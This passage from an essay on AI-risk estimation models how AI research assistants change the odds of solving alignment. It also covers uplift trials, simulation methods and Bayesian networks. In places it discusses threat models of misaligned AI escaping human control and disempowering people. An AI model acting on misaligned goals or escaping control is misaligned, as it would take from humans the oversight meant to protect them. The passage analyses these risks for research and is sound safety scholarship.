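A simple conversion starts with a guess about how much work alignment needs. Suppose the answer is between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range (1,000 to 10,000, then 10,000 to 100,000, and so on). Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. There are four steps, so each has a 25% chance of containing the answer. If researchers can do E researcher-years of useful work before anyone deploys dangerous systems, then within this range

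P(success) = log10(E / 1,000) / 4

With 10,000 researcher-years, the chance of success is 25%, the same as the unassisted rate in the invented example. With 100,000, it is 50%. Every tenfold increase adds 25 percentage points, and every doubling adds about 7.5.

The range is also invented, but it covers the older engineering problems that people compare with AI safety. Researchers who could do as much work as it took to make steam engines safe (perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years) would have a 29–37% chance of success. If they could match all the work on rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme, their chance would be 89%.

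Assistants may also shorten the time available, because the same systems speed up research on making AI more capable. Suppose they multiply the rate of alignment work by *m* and make dangerous systems arrive *c* times sooner. Useful work then changes by a factor of m/c, and

Change in the chance of success = 25 × log10(m / c) percentage points

If assistants make alignment research ten times faster but cut the available time to a quarter, researchers get 2.5 times as much done, which raises the success rate from 25% to about 35%. With s1 at 35% instead of 60%, assistance lowers the risk in the example by 1.8 percentage points, to 20.7%, instead of by 6.3 points. If the speedup *m* equals the factor *c* by which the available time shrinks, assistance adds nothing.

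In the example, AI assistance raises the chance of success by 35 percentage points, which requires about 25 times as much useful work. If the available time also falls to a quarter, alignment research has to go 100 times as fast.

These results depend heavily on how uncertain someone is about the difficulty. If the range covered eight tenfold steps instead of four, getting 2.5 times as much done would raise the chance of success by five percentage points instead of ten. For someone certain that the work would take between 10,000 and 100,000 researcher-years, the same help would add 40 points. If there is a 40% chance that no amount of this kind of work would be enough, every gain shrinks by 40%.

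The chance of success also depends on how much work people have already done. Suppose the range describes all the work alignment needs from the beginning of the field, and people have already done 10,000 researcher-years without solving it. That rules out the lowest step. Another 10,000 researcher-years would then have only a 10% chance of solving it, and another 25,000 would have an 18% chance.

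The conversion counts only work that helps, so thousands of agent-years of research could add nothing to E if the research contained the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about. The conversion also treats alignment as a single job, so it leaves out feedback from one generation of AI to the next.

### More researchers and faster coding

A company can run many copies of an AI researcher, but 100 times as many researchers usually won't get 100 times as much done. They duplicate one another's work, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A common way to represent this is to raise the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of 0.5, for instance, output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so 100 times as many get ten times as much done.

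The table shows what happens in the example if assistants provide 100 times as many researchers and cut the available time to a quarter.

| Power | Increase in the rate of work | Increase in total work | Assisted success rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no diminishing returns) | 100 times | 25 times | 60% | 16.2% |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 7.9 times | 47% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 2.5 times | 35% | 20.7% |
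| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 0.8 times | 22% | 23.0% |

In the last row, assistants raise the risk slightly above the 22.5% it would be without them. Below a power of about 0.3, the extra researchers no longer make up for the lost time.

There is little evidence about the right power for alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. If so, the first extra researchers could work on separate problems without hindering one another. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how long last month's work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire as replacements. METR expected higher answers to the question about copies, because dividing work among people makes it less efficient, but didn't clearly find this. The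 answers were guesses about imaginary colleagues, so they are weak evidence of how thousands of AI researchers would work together.

Assistants may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose a researcher spends a share β of her time on coding and the rest on everything else, and AI makes her coding *g* times faster. Economists often describe the overall gain with this formula:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

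Here σ measures how well extra coding can make up for less of the other work, and the formula assumes that she divides her time in the best way. Suppose she spent half her time coding before AI, and AI now makes her coding ten times faster. If extra code can't replace any of the other work (σ = 0), her output rises by a factor of only 1.8, and it could never more than double even if coding took no time. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), her output rises by a factor of 5.5. Under the conversion, the same improvement in coding could therefore add from 6.5 to 18.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

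A study of software companies suggests that the low end is realistic for at least some work. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found developers produced 30% more code with AI, but with no statistically significant increase in completed software. Colleagues had to review the extra code, and the average review time rose from 7.0 days to 10.5. Alignment research also depends on people checking the results. If AI speeds up only the experiments, s1 may be barely higher than s0.

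### When alignment and catastrophe can come in either order

The conversion still uses a fixed deadline, but an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest lets the deadline vary as well. Its author objects that models like Carlsmith's estimate the probability that each step towards catastrophe happens, but not when, so they can't represent researchers solving a hard alignment problem just before it is too late.

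The author models a race between three possible outcomes: an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, researchers solve alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic strikes. Whichever happens first prevents the others. The author took the dates from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk and simulated the race thousands of times. To isolate the effect of timing, the author varied only the dates and kept the probability of each step fixed. The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third.

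The survey's median date for solving alignment was 2060, and its median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057. In a model that uses only these medians, researchers always finish a few years late. The simulation also includes the dates from the roughly one-fifth of respondents who expected alignment to come first, so researchers sometimes finish in time. For example, suppose catastrophe is due in 2055 and researchers are equally likely to solve alignment in 2040 or 2080. They have a 50% chance of solving it before the catastrophe, even though the average date for alignment is 2060.

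Successful research accounts for only part of the reduction. The author notes that quite a lot of the probability moved to other bad outcomes, such as nuclear war or permanent totalitarian rule. The model also treats alignment as one discovery that ends the danger. The risk fell further in an exploratory version where a reliable test for misalignment was enough if it came before AI systems had power, because governments might then ban unsafe systems. Assistants might produce such a test sooner than a full solution.

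The model has no AI assistants in it, but a simpler race shows how they could matter. Suppose that in any year the chance of solving alignment stays constant, and so does the chance that dangerous systems arrive. If researchers solve alignment at a rate *a* and dangerous systems arrive at a rate *k*, then

P(alignment comes first) = a / (a + k)

A 25% chance of success means that *k* is three times *a*. If assistants make alignment arrive ten times faster and dangerous systems four times faster, the ratio of *a* to *k* goes from 1:3 to 10:12, and the chance of success rises to 45%. The log-uniform conversion gave 35% for the same assistance.

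The results differ because the two calculations treat past failure differently. With constant rates, researchers who have failed for 20 years are as likely to succeed next year as they were in their first year. In the log-uniform version, 20 years of failure is evidence that the problem is hard. In both versions, though, the chance of success stays the same if alignment and danger speed up equally.

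### Trials with and without AI tools

Random assignment is the cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds people up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial in which METR recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on mature software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers' estimates of the effect were too favourable by about 40 percentage points.

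METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR doesn't trust these figures much and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back tasks for the same reason, and one never finished a task METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

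A newer design compares two AI models, so no one has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up over working without AI could be much larger, or it could be smaller if Opus 4.6 slows people down on this task.

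AI can also increase the speed of work more than its value. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates put the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher using AI to build an elaborate dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken her far longer, but without AI she might sensibly not have built it. Even the value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported very large gains. It could see the finished work in two of those cases, and concluded that both people had overstated their gains.

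The table puts these results through the log-uniform conversion, as if they applied to alignment research and the available time did not change.

| Measurement | Speed or value compared with the alternative | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial | 0.84 times | −1.9 points |
| Follow-up, new developers | 1.04 times | +0.4 points |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 1.22 times | +2.2 points |
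| Survey, value of work | 1.4 to 2 times | +3.7 to +7.5 points |
| Survey, speed of work | 3 times | +11.9 points |
| Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times | +6.4 points |

None of the measured gains comes near the 35 points in the invented example. This doesn't refute that figure, because s1 refers to assistants that may be far more capable than the tools in these studies. But someone who believes in an effect that large has to base that belief on expected progress in AI. Most of the participants were writing software, and none were trying to solve alignment.

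### Agents that do the research themselves

Experiments on alignment research have produced larger effects, though for a narrower kind of work. Chen and colleagues compared their agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on seven of their ten problems. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, which the team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

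The contest favored the agents, which saw their scores and could try again, while the human researchers got one attempt and no results to learn from. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so its score probably benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't call this a direct comparison. To test whether human guidance helped the agents, they started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets performed about equally well.

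In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is some evidence that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, but only for the ten kinds of failure that the audit covered.

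Wen and colleagues also report that agents did better than human researchers on a single scored problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Both experiments suggest a large speed-up where agents can use a score to track their progress. Neither compares human researchers with and without assistants, so neither measures s1 − s0, even for its own problems.

Agents have done much worse without a score to guide them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, the other about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and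 extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on the conference's six-point scale.

They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

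Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The agents also worked alone. A human researcher could have supplied the missing judgment and left the engineering to them, which is closer to what s1 describes. If engineering is half of the work and the other half has no substitute, even perfect help with engineering would at most double the researcher's output, which equals 7.5 points in the conversion.

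Agents are improving quickly on shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. These are OpenAI's own measurements of ordinary AI research, so they are better evidence of how soon useful assistants will arrive than of how much those assistants would help with alignment.

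### How much time assistance costs

The same progress also brings dangerous systems closer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside measurement of this acceleration at one company. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

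The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The benchmarks mostly test tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

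Suppose that faster AI research proportionally shortens the time until dangerous systems arrive. The effect of assistance then depends on how much it speeds up alignment research compared with the rest of AI research.

| Speed-up of alignment research | Change in success if danger comes 1.4 times sooner | Change if it comes twice as soon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0 | −3.9 points |
| 2 times | +3.9 points | 0 |
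| 10 times | +21.3 points | +17.5 points |

The first two rows use the range of gains in value that people reported in METR's survey. On those figures, present assistance could be slightly good, neutral or slightly bad for alignment. The comparison is rough, because a gain for one worker doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR gives this as one reason to put little weight on informal polls in which Anthropic staff said they worked up to 12 times as fast.

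Chen and colleagues suspect that the balance between alignment and capabilities research may get worse. Their agents could test an idea in about half an hour, but more serious alignment failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Capabilities research tends to get quicker feedback, so assistants may speed it up more. Developers can counter this by giving alignment researchers a larger share of the assistants and computing power.

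### Why s1 minus s0 is not the effect of having assistants

Subtracting s0 from s1 compares futures with assistants to futures without them, and these may differ in other ways too. Developers who make sure alignment researchers have good assistants are probably more careful in general. Slow AI progress could also give people more time both to prepare assistants and to solve alignment.

In the invented example, 600 of 1,000 futures lack default alignment. Suppose developers are careful in half of these and hurried in the rest, and assistants are available in 80% of the careful futures but 40% of the hurried ones.

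| Developers | Assistants | Futures | Alignment solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | 240 | 168 | 70% |
| Careful | No | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Hurried | Yes | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| Hurried | No | 180 | 27 | 15% |

Researchers succeed in 216 of the 360 futures with assistants and 60 of the 240 without, so s1 is still 60% and s0 is still 25%. But assistants raise the success rate by only 15 points when developers are careful and 25 when they are hurried. To find the average effect, weight each difference by how common that kind of developer is:

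Effect = 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.55) + 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.20

The other 15 of the 35 points arise because careful developers are more common in the futures with assistants. The calculation works only if carefulness is the only relevant difference between the two groups of futures.

The risk of catastrophe is still 16.2%, because a forecast needs only the conditional probabilities, but the estimated effects of intervening change. Removing assistants from every future would raise the risk to 19.5%, not the 22.5% that the basic formula gives, so assistants lower the risk by 3.3 points instead of 6.3. Guaranteeing assistants in every future would lower the risk to 13.5%, not the formula's 12%, because the guarantee wouldn't make hurried developers more careful.

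While OpenAI's agents were improving, the number of workweeks its staff spent on safety and alignment also rose, by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires. The growth sped up after the company responded to the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI's alignment results improved over those months, anyone comparing January with September would credit the assistants with some of what the extra people did. METR's trials avoid this problem by assigning tools at random, but nobody can randomly choose which futures have AI assistants.

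The comparison can also understate how much assistants help. Competition might push developers to build good assistants early and also make them hurry. If assistants were available in 40% of the careful futures and 80% of the hurried ones, with the same four success rates, researchers would succeed 50% of the time with assistants and 45% without. The difference would be five percentage points, although the true effect of assistants would still be 20 points.

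If a shortage of computer chips slows AI progress, the extra time for alignment research isn't an effect of the assistants, so a fair comparison should hold it fixed. But if the assistants themselves bring dangerous systems closer, the lost time is part of their effect. In the log-uniform conversion, assistants that make alignment research ten times faster add 25 points to the chance of success if the time stays the same. If they also cut that time to a quarter, they add only ten points, and comparing only futures with equal time would overstate their effect by 15 points.

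## Combining uncertain and dependent estimates in a simulation

The evidence on default alignment and research assistants is too limited to give an exact value for any input to the basic formula. In a Monte Carlo simulation, people can enter a range for each input instead. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times.

### Running the basic formula many times

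The first step is to choose a distribution for each input, which sets how likely each value is. For the invented example, suppose D ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, A and s1 from 0.3 to 0.9, s0 from 0 to 0.5, and h from 0.2 to 0.8. Every value within a range is equally likely, and each range is centered on the value used so far.

The computer then draws one value for each input and puts all five into the formula. Four draws might look like this:

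| D | A | s1 | s0 | h | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 9.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 32.8% |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 18.2% |

The last step is to summarise the results. These four draws average 17.6%, but four is far too few for a reliable average. With 10,000 draws, the average would almost always be within 0.3 percentage points of 16.2%, the answer from the original calculation. The median would be about 14%, and the middle 90% of results would run from about 5% to 33%.

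That spread comes entirely from the input ranges someone chose at the start. If that person was overconfident, the result will be too narrow, however many draws the computer makes.

### Finding the inputs that matter most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values. Raising D alone from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the risk from 16.2% to 10.8%, and raising s1 alone from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers it from 16.2% to 12.6%. The table shows the effect of moving each input from the bottom of its range to the top.

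| Input | Risk at the bottom of the range | Risk at the top | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 6.5% | 25.9% | 19.4 points |
| D | 24.3% | 8.1% | 16.2 points |
| s1 | 21.6% | 10.8% | 10.8 points |
| A | 19.4% | 13.1% | 6.3 points |
| s0 | 19.2% | 13.2% | 6.0 points |

A ranks slightly above s0 only because its range is wider. Research on an input is most useful when the result is sensitive to that input and the input's value is very uncertain. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 8.8 points across all the draws. Learning that h is exactly 0.5 would reduce it to 6.4 points, while learning that A is exactly 0.6 would reduce it only to 8.5.

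The effects of changing two inputs don't always add up. Raising D to 0.6 removes 5.4 points of risk and raising s1 to 0.8 removes 3.6, but doing both removes 7.8 points instead of 9, because better research matters less when it is needed in fewer futures. One way to divide the 7.8 points between the two changes is to average each change's effect over the orders in which they could happen. Raising D removes 5.4 points if it comes first and 4.2 if it comes second, so its share is 4.8. The share for s1 is 3.0, and the two shares add up to 7.8.

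These shares are called Shapley values. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* presents nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyber attacks and uses Shapley values to work out how much each factor contributes to the total risk. It compares current AI risk management to nuclear safety before 1975, when the US regulator published the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor safety.

### Why wider ranges leave the average alone

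The average of the simulation matches the original 16.2% because of a rule about products. If E stands for the average, then for any two uncertain quantities

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + cov(X, Y)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if X and Y tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. The basic formula never multiplies an input by itself, so if all five inputs are independent, every covariance is zero and the average risk equals the formula's result for the average inputs. The simulation then adds a spread around 16.2% but doesn't change the average.

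Using the average of an uncertain quantity gives the wrong answer when the calculation multiplies that quantity by itself. Three generations of AI that each carry an independent 16.2% risk have a combined risk of 41%. Suppose instead that the risk per generation is either 5% or 27.4%, with equal probability, and is the same for all three. The average risk per generation is still 16.2%, but the combined risk is either 14% or 62%, which average to 38%.

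Someone deciding whether to accept a bet on the outcome needs only the average. The spread is useful because it suggests how far new evidence could move the estimate.

### One survey and five answers

A health economist argued in a 2022 essay that most people in the field had overlooked the importance of this spread. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, which estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI if somebody builds AGI. The fund gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans substantially.

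The economist asked 42 people, mostly readers of online forums about AI risk, for probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's six premises. A computer then created 5,000 imaginary respondents by picking an answer to each question at random from the real answers, and multiplied each one's answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. The essay summarised the results with an average of 1.6%.

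The method came from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of other civilisations when simple estimates suggest there should be many. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but that is a poor guide to whether any exist, because there is a 50% chance that none do.

The essay's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). For *n* forecasts, this mean is the *n*th root of the product of their odds, converted back into a probability. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average of the probabilities. Readers of the essay asked for other versions of the calculation, and the answer depended heavily on which mean the economist used and at what point in the calculation.

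| How to combine the survey answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply the steps | 18.7% |
| Take the arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply the steps | 9.7% |
| Multiply the imaginary respondents' answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each real respondent's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Multiply the imaginary respondents' answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

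The second and third results nearly agree, as expected from the rule about products, and missing survey answers probably explain the small gap. Drawing 5,000 imaginary respondents therefore barely changed the arithmetic mean. The low figure comes only from taking the geometric mean after multiplying.

Several readers objected that 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe if the rest of the essay is right. The simulation gives a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability.

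The same problem arises in betting. Suppose an event is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of happening, and a bet on it pays $80 if it happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 25%, which gives the bet an average gain of $5. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, which would give an average loss of $11, so anyone who used it would turn down a good bet.

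The economist argued in defence that the survey contained forecasts, and that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine them. Some of the critics partly agreed. If three equally trustworthy forecasters give odds of 1 to 1,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 10, the geometric mean is 1 to 100, or about 1%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 3.4% and mostly reflects the highest forecast. But this argument is about combining different people's answers to the same question. Applying the geometric mean of odds to each premise and then multiplying the results gives the table's 18.7%.

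The 1.6% is also an odd summary of the respondents' beliefs, since almost all of them had put the overall risk higher. All 44 people who answered a 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI risk also gave higher estimates, the lowest being 1.9%. The 1.6% figure depends heavily on a few extreme answers, and it rose to around 7% when the economist trimmed these at a reader's suggestion.

### What the low-risk worlds are

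The economist thought the distribution mattered more than any average, and didn't regard 1.6% as the essay's main result. In a reply to a reader, they compared AI risk to buying a house in a neighbourhood where some houses have faulty wiring. A buyer who knows only the average might put the chance of a fire at 10% a year. But if one bad electrician wired some of the houses, the chance is perhaps 50% in those and 1% in the rest. The buyer should find out who wired the house, then sell it if it was the bad electrician and stop worrying if it wasn't.

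The comparison works because there is a fact about the wiring that the buyer can discover. The essay's low-risk and high-risk worlds differ only in whose answers the computer happened to pick, so it is much less clear what fact separates them. The survey would record 50% both for a respondent who thinks alignment has an even chance of success whatever people do and for one who is completely unsure whether alignment is very easy or nearly hopeless.

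One critic pointed out that people can split any probability into "worlds" in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% and 10.1%, an even chance of 1% and 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and a nine-in-ten chance of 0.1%. These all have the same average but would have very different implications for policy. The essay's distribution is useful for planning only if it separates futures by something that people could learn or change.

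Leaving aside deliberate misuse, the question that best separated the essay's low-risk and high-risk results was whether misaligned AI would go on to disempower nearly everyone. This was also the only question on which self-described experts and other respondents differed substantially. The experts put the chance that people would fail to contain such a system at about three in four, and the others put it at about one in two. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about this step.

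### Adding expert disagreement and the outside view

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and how they affect one another. The project later turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model in Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises or select those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report.

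The probability that a reviewer gives to each premise is one layer of uncertainty, and the model treats disagreement among the reviewers as a second. To represent this disagreement, the MTAIR team fitted a curve to the reviewers' answers on each premise, as if the reviewers were a sample from a larger population of experts. The reviewers' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was 9.15%. In one version of the simulation, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%.

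In another of the project's charts, half of the simulated experts fall below 1%, far lower than the reviewers' median. This may be partly because the model draws the six answers independently. A simulated expert can easily get a very low answer on at least one premise, but a real expert who is pessimistic about one premise may well be pessimistic about the others.

The team used the model to examine the effect behind the 1.6% figure. They started with Carlsmith's 5% and made every premise more uncertain. The median risk fell to about 0.75%, which seems to mean that the less people know, the safer they are. But the average hardly moved. (It fell very slightly because the team had held the median of each premise fixed instead of its average.)

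Uncertainty about the probability of each step can lower the median risk without changing the mean. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. If each has a 50% chance, the risk is 25%. If each instead has either a 10% or a 90% chance, independently and with equal probability, the four equally likely risks are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is still 25%, but their median is 9%.

The effect reverses if the two steps are successes that humanity needs to survive. If each success has a 50% chance, the risk is 75%. If each chance is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other, the average risk is still 75%, but the median rises to 91%. So someone who reports medians can make uncertainty look reassuring or alarming just by changing how they describe the steps.

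The Analytica model also lets users give weight to an outside view, which estimates the risk by comparison with other cases. The team offers five comparisons:

- what happened to other species when a more intelligent one appeared
- how often detailed arguments for a coming catastrophe have been right
- how likely it is that the present century is the most important in history
- how accurate past forecasts of the distant future have been
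- how often people have overestimated the effects of a new technology

The first of these suggests a higher risk, and most of the others a lower one. Users decide how much risk the comparisons imply and how much to trust them relative to Carlsmith's argument. Suppose the outside view suggests a 2% risk, while the invented example gives 16.2%. Their weighted average is 12.7% if the example gets three times the weight of the outside view, and 9.1% if the weights are equal. The workshop participants who discussed the model recommended equal weights.

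This is a sensible way to allow for the chance that a detailed model has an error nobody has noticed. But the weights are guesses too, and here they move the result by more than three points. The five comparisons also shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence, because they overlap. Past forecasts of catastrophe are also forecasts of the future.

The team mainly hoped that a shared model would help people who disagree to discuss specific assumptions. They describe a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after analysts introduced a model. The case is encouraging, but the parties could presumably study reefs and platforms directly. Disagreement about AI risk may last longer because nobody can observe the later steps.

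### Easy and hard worlds

So far the simulations have drawn each input independently, but the same fact could affect several inputs. For example, if alignment is technically easy, ordinary training is more likely to produce aligned AI, and researchers are more likely to solve whatever problems remain.

Suppose that easy and hard worlds are equally likely. In easy worlds, D is 0.7 and researchers succeed 76% of the time when default alignment fails, counting the cases with and without assistants together. In hard worlds, D is 0.1 and they succeed 16% of the time. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.46, and h is 0.5 in both kinds of world. The table shows the risk for each combination.

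| | Researchers succeed 76% of the time | Researchers succeed 16% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| D is 0.7 | 3.6% | 12.6% |
| D is 0.1 | 10.8% | 37.8% |

A simulation that draws the two values separately produces all four combinations equally often, and the average result is 16.2%. But if one fact determines both values, only the 3.6% and 37.8% results can occur, and their average is 20.7%.

The mistake is to use 0.46, the average over all futures, as the success rate. Of 1,000 futures, 150 easy ones and 450 hard ones lack default alignment, so when default alignment has failed, the world is hard with a probability of 75%. The success rate in that group is 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.16, or 0.31. With this value, the basic formula gives the right answer:

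0.6 × (1 − 0.31) × 0.5 = 0.207

The rule about products gives the same result. The covariance between the chance that default alignment fails and the chance that researchers fail is 0.09. Multiplied by h, this covariance adds 4.5 percentage points to the original 16.2%.

The gap grows if hard worlds are also more dangerous after a failure. If h is 0.3 in easy worlds and 0.7 in hard ones, its average is still 0.5, but the total risk rises to 27.5%. This is 11 percentage points higher than in the original example, although all three inputs have the same averages.

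Dependence can also lower the risk, because people might put far more effort into alignment if ordinary training visibly failed. In the extreme case, researchers would succeed 76% of the time where D is 0.1 and only 16% of the time where it is 0.7. The risk would then be the average of 10.8% and 12.6%, or 11.7%. So someone who knows only that the inputs are dependent can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimate.

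A common cause also weakens backup plans. If three ways of getting assistants to cooperate each have an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 78%. If each instead has a 70% chance in easy worlds and a 10% chance in hard ones, and the two kinds of world are equally likely, the average for each is still 40%, but the chance that at least one works falls to 62%. In hard worlds, where people most need a backup, it is only 27%. A fourth method of the same kind would raise the 62% to just 67%, compared with 87% if all four were independent.

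A simulation can include a common cause by first drawing the type of world, easy or hard, and then drawing the other inputs from ranges that suit that type. These worlds differ in a fact that research might uncover, unlike the imaginary respondents in the survey. Learning that the world was easy would lower the estimate from 20.7% to 3.6%, and learning that it was hard would raise it to 37.8%.

### Drawing the causes as a network

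When a model has many common causes, people often arrange them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run to each event from the events that directly affect it. Each event also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those causes. In the example, one arrow would run from the difficulty of alignment to default alignment and another to the researchers' success.

The tables grow quickly with the number of direct causes. If every event either happens or doesn't, an event with two direct causes needs four probabilities, and one with five needs 32. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a feedback model like EleutherAI's would need a separate copy of each event for every time period.

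Another entry in the Future Fund's contest uses a network of 11 events to model existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AGI. Its author, who specialises in modelling uncertain reasoning rather than in AI, borrowed the structure from criminal trials. The AGI needs the means to cause a catastrophe, a motive (misaligned goals), and an opportunity (escape from human control). Someone must also build it, and people's incentives to build and use it depend on what they know about the danger.

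The entry estimated a 1.7% risk of AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 6.5% risk by 2100, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 4.3 percentage points. If AGI has been built by the given date, the estimates rise to 5.3% and 11.2%. The estimates come from 10,000 simulation draws for each date, but multiplying the central values for 2070 gives nearly the same answer.

| What has to happen by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above |
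|---|---|
| A workable design for AGI exists | 65% |
| Building it is feasible and affordable | 65% |
| The AGI operates somewhere that gives it the means to cause a catastrophe | 20% |
| It has misaligned goals and can escape control | 47% |
| Somebody builds it and it causes the catastrophe | 40% |
| *All of these* | 1.6% |

The network accounts for one common cause, which is that the AGI can't have the means, the motive or the opportunity without a workable design. Given this shared dependence, the chance that it has all three is 6.1%. Multiplying their separate probabilities of 13%, 44% and 44%, as if they were independent, would give 2.5%.

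Another common cause in the network makes very little difference. People who don't understand the system in which they use the AGI are more likely to give it misaligned goals and to let it escape control. If we assume there is a workable design, this common cause raises the chance that both happen from 46% to 47%. Adding an arrow makes a model more complete, but it can have a tiny effect if the cause is weak.

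The 1.6% in the table depends much more on a single guess, the author's 20% chance that the AGI has enough access to cause a catastrophe. If that chance were 60%, the 1.6% would become 4.7%. The author strongly recommended more research on this probability.

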